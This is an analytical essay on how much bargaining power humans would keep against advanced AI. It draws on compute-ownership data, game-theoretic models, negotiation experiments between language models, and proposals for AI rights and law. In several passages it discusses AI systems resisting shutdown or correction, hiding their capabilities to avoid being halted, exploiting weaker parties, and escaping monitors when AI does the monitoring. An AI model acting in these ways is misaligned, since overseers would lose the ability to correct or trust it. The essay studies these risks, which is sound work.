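Computing power is a concrete measure of how divided human holdings are, since companies need it to build and run AI systems. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

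Companies that develop AI often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table gives its estimates of how much computing power the largest developers used in December 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column compares these estimates with a world total of roughly 16 million units in operation, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

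| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

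The shares would be about a third larger if only 12 million units were in operation, which Epoch AI considers possible. Much of the rest runs other things, such as Instagram's recommendation systems. If an AI system began to act on its own account, the resources it could immediately reach would probably be closer to what its developer uses than to what its developer owns.

Rivals also depend on one another. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year to use one data centre and part of another. Such deals could make it easier to restrain an AI system that its developer had lost control of, because the owner of the chips could cut off the system's access to them. They could also leave the developer renting the chips with less bargaining power than the share of computing power it uses implies.

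Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power that buyers have acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is higher than in the count by owner, partly because that count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) reports that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

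All these chips belong to companies or other human organisations, so humanity's share of AI computing power is 100% on paper. That figure is a poor guide to how humans would fare in a bargain with AI systems. No single company owned a majority of the computing power at the end of 2025. If the American government could direct the five largest owners, it would control a majority. Whether it could do so in a crisis depends on law and politics, which chip counts don't measure.

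Many people who study computing power treat other humans as the competition. For example, in *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and argue that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. A government that fears a rival government more than it fears AI has a reason to give its own AI systems more control if this helps it compete. Humans as a whole could lose influence this way even as each government tries to gain it.

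Divided owners may struggle to act together when they need to, because each is tempted to leave the common defence to others. Suppose ten owners each hold 20 of humans' 200 units, and every unit that one of them spends on common defence saves 0.3 units for each of the ten. If all of them spend 10 units, each saves 30. But an owner that stops contributing keeps its 10 units and loses only 3. The rest could punish it by cutting their own contributions, but they would also hurt themselves.

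*A Theory of International Co-operation* examines a similar problem among countries that have no authority above them. It finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement, though "small" can mean fewer than three for some problems and as many as 200 for others. An agreement among all 200 or so countries can last only when the gains from cooperating are small. Protecting humanity's position against AI powers could bring very large gains, which on this model would make worldwide cooperation harder to sustain.

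The concentration of computing power could make an agreement easier to reach, since one among two governments and a handful of companies might cover most of the world's AI chips. But its parties would have little reason to bargain for anyone else, and most people own no AI chips. The group could also become smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if two companies began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Everyone else, including governments, might then have to bargain with those two companies before they could bargain with any AI system.

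## What can humans bargain with once AI systems no longer need them?

AI systems still depend on people to make their chips, run power stations and repair data centres. Some writers hope this will keep relations between humans and AI good for both, since each side would lose by driving the other away. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. But he notes that if more energy means more computing power, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

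A relationship that benefits both species, which biologists call a mutualism, often breaks down when one partner stops needing the other. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although people weren't hostile to the animals. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that humans could face a similar problem. As AI becomes more capable, being useful to it will no longer protect them, and they will stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them.

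### A peaceful deal can leave humans worse off

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, so humans in this model have satiable values, like the parent in the running example. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of 0.632. This is their no-interaction baseline. AI then makes resources more productive. If they become 10 times as productive, a share of 0.1 gives humans 0.632 again, and any larger share makes them better off than they were before AI.

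Bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is what they would have if cooperation broke down. This can be less than they had before AI, because they could lose resources in a fight or AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Suppose a breakdown would halve humans' baseline payoff to 0.316, and the AI can produce nothing unless humans get at least 5% of the resources, the minimum needed to sustain the workers and institutions it relies on. If the AI has all the bargaining power (a bargaining weight of 1), it will offer exactly 5%. Humans should accept, because this gives them 0.39 instead of 0.316. Both sides prefer the deal to a breakdown, and nobody has used force. But humans are more than a third worse off than they were before AI, even though the AI could produce nothing without them.

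Mohseni compares each deal with the world before AI because he is testing the hope that AI will make humans better off. He does not claim that this is the right standard for judging a deal. If humans need a 10% share, a deal that gives them 11% and the AI 89% would pass, although many people would consider it unfair.

### Dependence and the ability to impose costs

Whether humans can stay above their baseline depends mainly on four things. The first is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could keep up without human help, so an AI that could keep up 80% has an independence of 0.8. The second is its capability, which is how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources. The third is the losses each side could inflict on the other if bargaining fails. Mohseni expresses humans' losses as a fraction of their baseline payoff, and the AI's losses as a fraction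 of what it could produce with all the resources. The fourth is the AI's alignment, the weight from 0 to 1 that it puts on the human payoff, with the rest on its own goal.

An AI with no alignment gives up resources only to avoid a larger loss. It will therefore accept a deal that keeps humans above their baseline only if

dependence on humans + cost humans can impose > share humans need

If humans need 10% of the resources, a deal is possible when the AI depends on them for 8% of its output and they could destroy another 4%, because the AI would lose 12% without a deal. If better robots then reduce that dependence to 3%, the AI would lose only 7%, so it would rather let the talks fail than leave humans 10% of the resources.

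This condition does not depend directly on the AI's capability. If an AI becomes a thousand times more capable but still needs humans for a fifth of its output, what it would lose without them also grows a thousandfold. Capability matters indirectly, because a more capable AI may need less human help and because a fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of its output. If humans could destroy 5 units of output, an AI producing 50 units would lose a tenth of its output, while one producing 500 would lose a hundredth.

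Even when the condition holds, humans may not get a good deal. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, a deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without the other, but humans and an unaligned AI reached such a deal in only 37%. In the other cases where one was possible, the AI had enough bargaining power to insist on worse terms for humans. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

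The condition is easier to meet if the economy grows enormously. In the running example, humans had 90 units before the change, so 90 of the new total of 20,000, or 0.45%, would leave them as well off as before. An AI that depended on humans for 1% of its output could rationally leave them up to 200 units. If it did not need them at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than 90 units' worth of what it could produce.

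Mohseni assumes that the damage humans can do will shrink relative to what AI can produce. This seems likely for a fixed stock of weapons, but some kinds of damage might grow with the AI economy. For example, a fault in software that every data centre uses might disable the same fraction of a large AI economy as of a small one. On the other hand, Mohseni also assumes that humans would carry out their threat if bargaining failed. Like the landowner who threatened the builder, they might not be believed if doing so would hurt them too.

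Threatening an AI also protects humans less reliably than being needed by it, because an AI that does not need humans has a reason to disarm them, as the target of any deterrent does.

In the models of conflict, a side's share of resources helped determine its chance of winning. In this model, the share is a result of the bargain, and humans' leverage comes from how much the AI depends on them and how much damage they could do relative to its output. Two groups that each hold 1% of all resources could have very different leverage if one owns the only factories that make a vital chip component and the other owns hotels. A larger share can still help, because it can pay for factories or weapons. But someone with absolute values should care less about the size of her share than about what an AI would lose by taking it.

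### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once an AI needs nothing from humans and they can't hurt it, every unit of resources it leaves them is one it can't use for its own goal, so it will leave them enough only if it cares about them.

Let κ be the AI's capability, x the share humans need and b their baseline payoff of 0.632. Leaving humans the share x costs the AI κx of its own goal and gives them b. If the AI's alignment is a, it gives the human gain a weight of a and its own loss a weight of 1 − a. The deal is worthwhile to it only if ab is greater than (1 − a)κx, which means that

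a > κx / (κx + b)

If κ is 10 and x is 0.1, the AI gives up 1 unit of its own goal to give humans 0.632, so its alignment must exceed about 0.61. If κ is 100, it gives up 10 units for the same human payoff, and its alignment must exceed 0.94. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. The last column of the table gives the alignment required if the AI also has all the bargaining power.

| AI capability (κ) | Productivity of resources in human hands (s) | Share humans need (x) | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if AI has all the bargaining power |
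|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the last two rows, human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. Humans need fewer and fewer resources, so the AI continues to give up only 1 unit of its goal to provide for them, and the minimum alignment required stays at about 0.61. Growth can therefore keep that minimum from rising, but it can't remove the need for alignment, because an AI that cared nothing for humans would still gain by taking their last thousandth of the resources.

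Technology may not reduce human needs forever, because people need some land, food and energy however productive the economy becomes. If the share of resources they need stopped falling while the AI's capability kept rising, the level of alignment required would rise again.

The exact figures apply only within the model, because they depend on the units we choose for the AI's goal and the human payoff. We could not test a real system and find that its alignment is 0.94. The trend does carry over beyond the model, in that for any fixed choice of units, the alignment humans need approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to theirs.

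### Are AI goals insatiable?

The claim that humans would need almost perfect alignment therefore depends on AI goals being insatiable. One argument that they would be is that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another computer. But Mohseni must assume something stronger, that as an AI's capability rises, the value it places on another unit of resources grows without bound relative to the value humans place on that unit when they hold the share they need.

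He checked how much this matters by solving the model again for an AI whose goal does not become more valuable to it as its capability grows. Alignment above 0.9 was needed in about 42% of the original cases and in none of the new ones. Among the cases where AI was most independent, had the most bargaining power and could hurt humans most, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51. The fraction of cases in which exchange alone kept humans above their baseline did not change.

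An AI that is nearly satisfied by 90% of all resources would need far less alignment still. Suppose an extra unit there adds only a thousandth as much to its goal as it would if the AI valued every unit equally. Suppose also that κ is 100, humans need a share of 0.1, and the AI has all the bargaining power. The required alignment is then about 0.03 instead of 0.96. But if κ rises a thousandfold and the AI's goal is otherwise unchanged, the requirement returns to 0.96. Diminishing returns protect humans only if they outpace the growth in what the AI can do with each unit.

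Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them, and that it would gain little from taking what they have if its goal is bounded. Mohseni agrees that satisfying humans would take few resources in this case if they cared only about consumption. He also accepts that if an AI can get everything it wants without touching human resources, humans keep their baseline when bargaining fails.

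But humans may also want to be able to correct AI systems, and an AI has a reason to resist correction even if its goal is bounded. Suppose humans put 40% of the weight in their values on control and 60% on consumption. Suppose also that the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to it if humans leave it alone, and that full control would give humans a 50% chance of changing that goal. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power would then accept full human control only if its alignment were at least 0.5. If human oversight made correction certain, the minimum would rise to 0.67. This minimum does not depend on the AI's capability, so this part of the argument still holds if AI goals turn out to be satiable.

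In a multipolar future, different AI systems may have different goals. One system with insatiable goals could threaten humans even if the others have modest goals, unless the others restrain it. The risk therefore depends on more than whether a typical AI would have insatiable goals.

### Who benefits from being needed?

If several AI systems compete to work with humans, they bid up the share of resources they offer, but only as far as human help is worth to them. An AI that depends on humans for 20% of its output could end up offering them a fifth of all resources, twice as much as they need if x is 0.1. But if it depends on them for only 2%, it won't offer more than 2%, however many competitors it has.

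Competition among humans has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI needs a certain metal, and ten identical mining companies can each supply all of it. If one asks for more than its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal), another can undercut it. In Mohseni's model, every company therefore ends up with only that payoff, however badly the AI needs the metal. If the ten companies sold the metal jointly, they could charge much more. Humans who depend on wages face the same problem, because workers who can replace one another have little individual leverage even if AI needs workers in general.

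The few American companies that own most of the world's AI chips could have a great deal of leverage over an AI that needs those chips, provided they do not undercut one another, while everyone else could have very little. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5% of humans control what the AI needs. These owners stay above their baseline, even if the AI has no alignment, until its independence reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5.

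Much of that gap comes from his assumptions that the rest of the population starts with less bargaining power than the owners and would lose more in a breakdown. If the two groups had the same bargaining power and potential losses, the rest of the population would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Still, the example shows how humans could control computing power without that control protecting most people, whose position would depend on whether the owners cared about them.

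### Would caring AI systems survive?

An aligned AI leaves humans some resources that an unaligned one would keep for itself. If AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, aligned systems are at a disadvantage.

Suppose aligned systems give humans 10% of their resources and unaligned systems give them nothing. Suppose also that monitors catch half the unaligned systems and remove 30% of the resources of those they catch. An unaligned system then loses 15% on average, which is more than the 10% it saves, so unaligned systems die out. If the penalty were only 15%, the average loss would be 7.5%, and unaligned systems would take over.

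The situation is less stable if aligned AI systems do the monitoring. With a 30% penalty, and monitors that would catch half the unaligned systems if nearly all AI were aligned, the tipping point comes when a third of AI systems are unaligned. Below that share, monitoring works well enough for aligned systems to recover. Above it, there are too few honest monitors, and unaligned systems spread until no aligned systems remain. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch.

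He also finds that a few caring systems may not be enough, contrary to the hope that aligned AI powers would advocate for humans among the other powers. If several systems care about humans, each benefits when another provides for them, so each prefers to leave that to the others. The systems that do provide for humans grow more slowly. As long as one system with any resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to or below the level humans need to match their baseline.

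The weakest assumption here is that AI systems spread in proportion to what they keep. At present, companies decide which models to copy and which to retire, and customers can abandon a model that behaves badly. Mohseni counts both as penalties, so his condition can hold without formal monitoring. The process would then be closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection. But companies may reward the systems that earn them the most money, including those that do so by leaving less for other people. To penalize unaligned systems, companies would also have to notice which ones were unaligned.

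Humans might lose the ability to control AI partly because they stop maintaining their own skills. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people who stay independent of AI have fewer children, but only they reproduce in generations when the AI that others rely on fails. If independence reduces reproduction by 10% and such failures affect 2% of generations, a simple version of the model implies that the population grows fastest in the long run when 20% of people stay independent. That may be too few to keep AI under control, since natural selection need not favour as much independence as control requires. Greater reliance on AI would also make a breakdown more harmful to humans, which would weaken their position in Mohseni's bargain.

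### Should humans halt development while they can?

Mohseni also considers a two-period version. Humans can stop AI development after the first period and keep the deal they have, or they can let it continue and bargain later with a more capable and independent AI. They stop if they expect the later deal to be worse. Because of the commitment problem, they may stop even when continuing with a guaranteed share for humans would leave both sides better off.

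Partial alignment can make these wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, 86% if its alignment is 0.8, 43% at 0.99, and none at 0.998 or above. The share rises at first because an AI that cares about humans gives them a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The percentages apply only to the situations he chose, but they suggest that a moderately trustworthy AI may be no easier to reach an agreement with than an untrustworthy one.

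If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-aligned system could have a reason to hide its abilities, which would make capability tests less useful for deciding when to stop.

To avoid wasteful halts, Mohseni recommends binding the AI to later terms while humans can still stop development.

### What happens when unequal AI models bargain?

Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that bargaining power rises with capability. Researchers have tested something close to this by having language models of different abilities bargain with each other. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of the market. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model,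 or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, since they gave their deals nearly the same fairness ratings as the others did. However, the participants were volunteers from one company, and the price differences could be overstated if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

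The advantage also appeared in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with sales between two copies of the strong model, weak sellers received about 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. A seller's profit is only the part of the price above cost, so a 9.5% price cut can remove a much larger fraction of the profit. Larger versions of the same Qwen model also tended to get better deals as buyers and as sellers.

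A more capable model does not always get the larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the gains from trade when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52% when it was the buyer. But Qwen3-Max, another company's flagship, kept only 27% when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google.

The researchers also told the models how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. In negotiations between the GPT models, buyers got about 67% of the gains when delay hurt them less than the seller and about 26% when it hurt them more, a much larger difference than the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Even so, the models tended to divide the gains more equally than theory predicts. Across the models tested against copies of themselves, buyers in the weaker position got about 40% rather than the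 predicted 13%.

Other models made poor use of advantages that researchers gave them. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (*LLM Rationalis?*, 2025) simulated house sales in which some models had a better alternative to a deal or more time to reach one. The four small OpenAI models they tested mostly ignored these advantages, and the more capable models did not bargain better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) told models negotiating a car sale what the other side cared about most. The models understood this information, but when only the seller had it, the seller did worse and the buyer did better.

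These results suggest that capability often helps a model bargain, but less reliably than Mohseni assumes. The gap in ability between the models was also modest compared with the one he has in mind, and in most of the experiments neither model could harm the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence about bargaining skill than about dependence or the ability to harm the other side, which limit how much skill can matter.

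Newer models have much more consistently exploited a partner who has lost its leverage. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol act as buyers and sellers of specialised equipment. The seller could spend $8,000 adapting a machine, which would raise its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but not its value to anyone else. Once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer almost nothing for the machine, because the seller had no alternative.

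In an earlier experiment with human subjects, 41.5% of sellers adapted the product without a contract. This rose to 67.2% when the buyer had an option to buy at a fixed price but could decline it and offer less. AI sellers never adapted the machine in either situation. When the researchers asked AI buyers what they would pay for a machine the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000. But when the contract allowed a sale only at the fixed price, AI sellers adapted the machine every time.

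Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change whether sellers adapted the machine, so the models were not simply following an instruction to be ruthless. They may partly have recognised a textbook problem, and each game was played only once, so neither side had a reputation to protect. Still, the experiment suggests that humans should not count on AI systems to share the sense of fairness that sometimes stops people from exploiting a weaker party. Humans could be in the seller's position if they build power stations and chip factories useful only to AI before agreeing on terms.

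## Can trade, law and property rights protect a party with a small share?

In that last experiment, a fixed-price contract protected a seller who had no other leverage, because the rules of the game enforced it. Most people rely on enforced rules in a similar way every day. A retired teacher owns a tiny share of her country's resources and could not defend her house against the army, but she rarely has to worry about this. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people and is one of the richest countries per person, yet France and Germany do not seize its wealth. If humans could live as safely among AI powers, a person with absolute values would have little reason to mind a share of 1%.

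The protection that trade, law and property rights can give a party with a small share is probably the strongest objection to the instrumental case. The models of bargaining and war mostly assume that no higher authority enforces deals, but most owners of small shares live under an authority that does.

### Why the strong might obey laws that protect the weak

Robin Hanson has long argued that people worry too much about the values of future AI systems and too little about law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he says that if you had to move to another country, you would look for people you liked, cheap goods, demand for your skills and protection from theft, but you would probably not consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be like people choosing a country to retire in. They will have few skills to sell, so they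 will mostly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots do, even a small share of a very rich economy could pay for a comfortable life.

Everyone else could already agree to rob retirees, but they don't. Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains this partly by the effort of organising such a plan, which isn't worth it when the victim is small. The first seizure would also make the next one easier, so everyone would have more reason to fear becoming a victim. A group well integrated into society is also safer because it would hear about the plan early, could suggest other victims, and has friends and trading partners who would suffer from its loss. For this reason, Hanson wants future machine minds to live and trade under the same law as humans, and he thinks it might be especially unwise to treat minds copied from human brains as property.

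*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, describes how such a law could survive without goodwill. Members of a large group commit to siding with the victim whenever a stronger party attacks a weaker one. A member can break this commitment safely only if members holding a majority of the power break it at the same time. Recruiting that majority is dangerous, because each recruit could report the plot and might be punished for keeping quiet.

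The essay concedes that the safety of retirees is poor evidence for this mechanism, since most people would not rob them even if they could get away with it. A better test is how societies treat people whom the majority would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. The essay speculates that law protects even these people to some extent, but does not investigate the question in depth.

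#### The fear of being next

Selfish, risk-neutral parties can gain by robbing a weak one even when nobody knows who will be strong later, though some people argue that this uncertainty makes secure property an equilibrium. Suppose five equal AI powers hold 3,960 units each, and humans hold 200. If the powers take everything humans have and split it evenly, each gains 40 units. This might set a precedent for a second seizure, in which four of the powers rob the fifth. If each is equally likely to be the victim, each has a 20% chance of losing 4,000 units and an 80% chance of gaining 1,000. These average out to zero, so the precedent would not deter a risk-neutral power, which would still expect to gain 40 units by helping to rob the humans.

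The precedent matters more if seizures destroy resources. Suppose a second seizure would destroy a quarter of the victim's units, perhaps because of fighting. Each power would then lose 200 units on average if one occurred, so it should leave humans alone if robbing them creates more than a 20% chance of a second seizure. Risk aversion deters robbery even more strongly in this example. If nothing is destroyed but each power's satisfaction rises with the square root of its holdings, a chance of about 5% is enough to deter it.

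A power that expected to always be on the winning side would have much less to fear. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* also warns about an obvious dividing line between groups. If AI systems expect one another to side against humans, each can join in robbing them without fearing punishment. The robbery might also look like a special case that gives no indication of who would be next. If the chance of a second seizure were only 1%, the powers in both versions of the example should take the 200 units.

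Integration may not remove such a line. Germany's Jews were highly integrated before 1933, and many Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda lived in the same villages and married one another. In both countries, official labels helped the killers identify their victims. Nazi laws defined who counted as Jewish, and Rwandan identity cards recorded ethnicity. The line between humans and AI systems could be even clearer.

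The essay suggests blurring the line between humans and AIs by having many kinds of AI systems, including human-machine mixtures, and by applying one set of laws to them all. The American states that ban AI personhood are instead writing that line into law. Such bans keep ownership in human hands for now, but if AI systems became powerful anyway, they would have less reason to value a property system that excluded them.

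### Making trade worth more than war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Their argument relies more on what humans and AI systems can offer each other, whereas Hanson's relies mainly on what powerful parties fear from one another.

The proposal applies to moderately powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems that humans can reliably control, and they put today's systems in this group. They also exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because these might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. The range between these two groups is wide, and they think it could include some superintelligent systems.

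At present, a company can shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals it dislikes, and a system that foresees this has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Granting AI systems a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve it either, because such a right benefits them at humans' expense, which gives them reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting it.

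Courts can enforce small exchanges, however. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and then make more deals like it. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a successful surprise attack. Peace can then be an equilibrium, because each side would lose future trade by attacking.

But war remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by cooperating. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should attack if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. Contracts can therefore make peace possible without making it safe to trust the other side.

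Impatience is a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave it out of the model and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But suppose each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, because the parties value the future less or the relationship may end. All future exchanges together are then worth at most 3,000, however many there are. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the decline is less than 0.06% per exchange.

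A small share helps humans here because there is less to take. Suppose AI systems could seize humans' 200 units without losing any resources of their own, and they value each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. Trade would have to bring them more than 10 units a year to be worth more than the seizure. If humans held 2,000 units, trade would have to bring them more than 100 units a year.

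#### What could humans sell?

Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein think AI systems that outperform humans at everything might still hire humans, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI system whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to look after its servers, because any chips it used to control repair robots would not be finding primes.

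Whether trade protects humans depends on what the AI system is short of. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so a system that is short of chips can gain by hiring people. If it is short of energy, every human worker uses up some of the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein share Smith's worry that such a system might let humans starve. They also accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. Mohseni similarly concludes that the gains from trade vanish as AI stops depending on people.

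#### Rights and the off-switch

Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would prevent humans from switching off dangerous ones. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict with one another, and that courts could balance the rights of AI systems against those of humans too. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says that humans could take an AI system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. It also suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems a reason to cooperate.

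A temporary shutdown would reassure a system only if it trusted humans to switch it on again with its goals unchanged. But humans who shut it down because its goals seemed dangerous might well want to change those goals. A court could decide such cases, but the system would need to believe that humans would obey a ruling in its favour.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems some rights for human safety, including rights to improve themselves and to copy themselves without oversight. These limits could slow the kind of shift in power that makes promises hard to keep. But they would also create different laws for humans and AI systems, which *Might law save us from uncaring AI* advises against. Lawmakers might have to accept a clearer dividing line between humans and AI systems to slow the shift in power.

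### What if AI systems need nothing from humans?

Barnett (2024) shared an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's article and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance. But he also claimed that an AI has less reason to harm humans if it doesn't need them, which could be true even when humans have nothing to sell.

This has some merit, because needing people can itself be a reason to mistreat them. Slaveholders used violence to get labour they depended on, whereas an AI system with better robots would have no use for human slaves. It might still want property that humans own, but if the total of 20,000 units doubled every year, AI systems could produce another 200 units in about five days. Even a minor conflict with humans might use up more than that.

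The comparison holds only while AI systems can get from growth what they would otherwise take from others. Land and sunlight on Earth are limited, and AI systems may need them before they can use resources elsewhere. Humans could hold a large share of the resources that are useful now, even if it is a small share of everything the economy will eventually reach. Later, once there is nothing new to claim, one party may be able to gain resources only if another loses them.

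An AI system might also attack humans out of fear, rather than to take their property. In Salib and Goldstein's model, fear of being attacked is enough to make fighting worthwhile. Barnett's argument is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that humans can no longer shut down or retrain. Humans would have to become less of a threat without becoming too weak to protect themselves.

### Keeping the property and losing control

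Humans could lose much of their influence even if everyone obeyed the law. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humans who own most of the capital at the start of an AI boom with Europe's landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the important capital and dominated politics, but lost their leading position over the next century or two.

Millidge attributes this to a change in the most valuable kind of capital, from farmland to factories and railways. Much of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money, so existing owners could not buy a share in all of them. Owners who did invest often knew much less about a business than its managers did. AI systems running new companies could have a similar knowledge advantage over human shareholders.

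Even small losses to newcomers add up. If existing owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, a share of 90% takes about 450 rounds to fall to 1%. If they lose half each time, it takes only seven. Millidge expects that humans may become much richer meanwhile, as they do in the running example. His argument is a reason to expect humans' share to shrink, but it does not show that they would be poorer, which is what matters to someone with absolute values.

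The British aristocracy's later history shows how a loss of influence can affect wealth. Many families kept their estates, but Parliament raised inheritance taxes and financed land purchases by tenants in Ireland. Some landlords benefited from these sales, so this was far from outright seizure. Still, the law that protected their property also allowed other people to change what owning it was worth.

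AI systems with political power could use taxes in the same way. Suppose humans' 200 units earn 3% a year, but every owner must pay 5% of their holdings each year in a tax intended to push land and materials towards more productive uses. Humans would lose about 2% of their holdings each year and have fewer than their original 90 units after about 40 years. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies heavily enough to make their property rights worthless, because they would lose the benefits of trade. Humans would have that protection only if AI systems still wanted to trade with them.

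#### Governments that no longer need people

Human voters might stop such a tax if they still controlled the government. The writer Rudolf L worries about how governments will change once human labour loses its value. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed skilled workers and prosperous consumers to compete with one another. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. If AI systems can do all this work, a state may compete better by spending on them than on schools and hospitals.

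Governments could still pay everyone an income, and the wealth from AI might make this easy, but most people would have lost their main way of insisting on it. Rudolf L also expects that money will buy results more easily than before, because anyone who can pay for computing power can have the best AI workers. People who already own a lot of capital could become more powerful even as humanity as a whole lost influence.

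*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument beyond governments. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part in them. If AI systems replace people as workers, officials and creators, these institutions may gradually become less responsive to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losing human influence in one area can also weaken it in another, as when companies use money earned from AI to influence the law.

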